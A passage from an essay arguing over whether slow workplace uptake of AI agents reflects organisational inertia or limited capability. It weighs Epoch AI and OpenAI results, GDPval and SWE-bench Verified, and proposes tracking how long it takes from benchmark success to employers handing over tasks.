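But the results from Epoch AI and OpenAI suggest that capability is still a serious limit too. Both organisations have skilled staff who want to use agents, yet at OpenAI the agents left more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unfinished. Reorganising the workplace wouldn't have stopped GPT-6 Astra from mistaking its own error for a discovery. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Organisation is probably the main obstacle in work where agents are already reliable, and capability in other work.

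Benchmark builders can reply that the delay doesn't undermine their work. GDPval, for instance, is meant to measure what models can do before companies use them widely. On this view, an early warning should show high scores while productivity statistics are still flat. Epoch saw this sequence on a small scale with its charts, when the model first became good enough in a test and staff then handed over part of the work. OpenAI's finding about business use also supports this view.

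This reply is persuasive only if the test sets the same standard as the people who will use the work. Epoch could act on its result because its rubric described what it expects from employees. A company that relied on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have expected about twice as many usable changes as maintainers were willing to merge. The reply also needs a limit on the delay, because otherwise disappointing data could never count against it. Benchmark builders could set one by recording when agents first pass each kind of task and when employers start giving it to them. If employers handed over most tasks within, say, three years, a new high score would be a useful forecast. If people were still doing most of them after ten years, either the test had measured the wrong thing or Kapoor and colleagues were right about how slowly organisations change.
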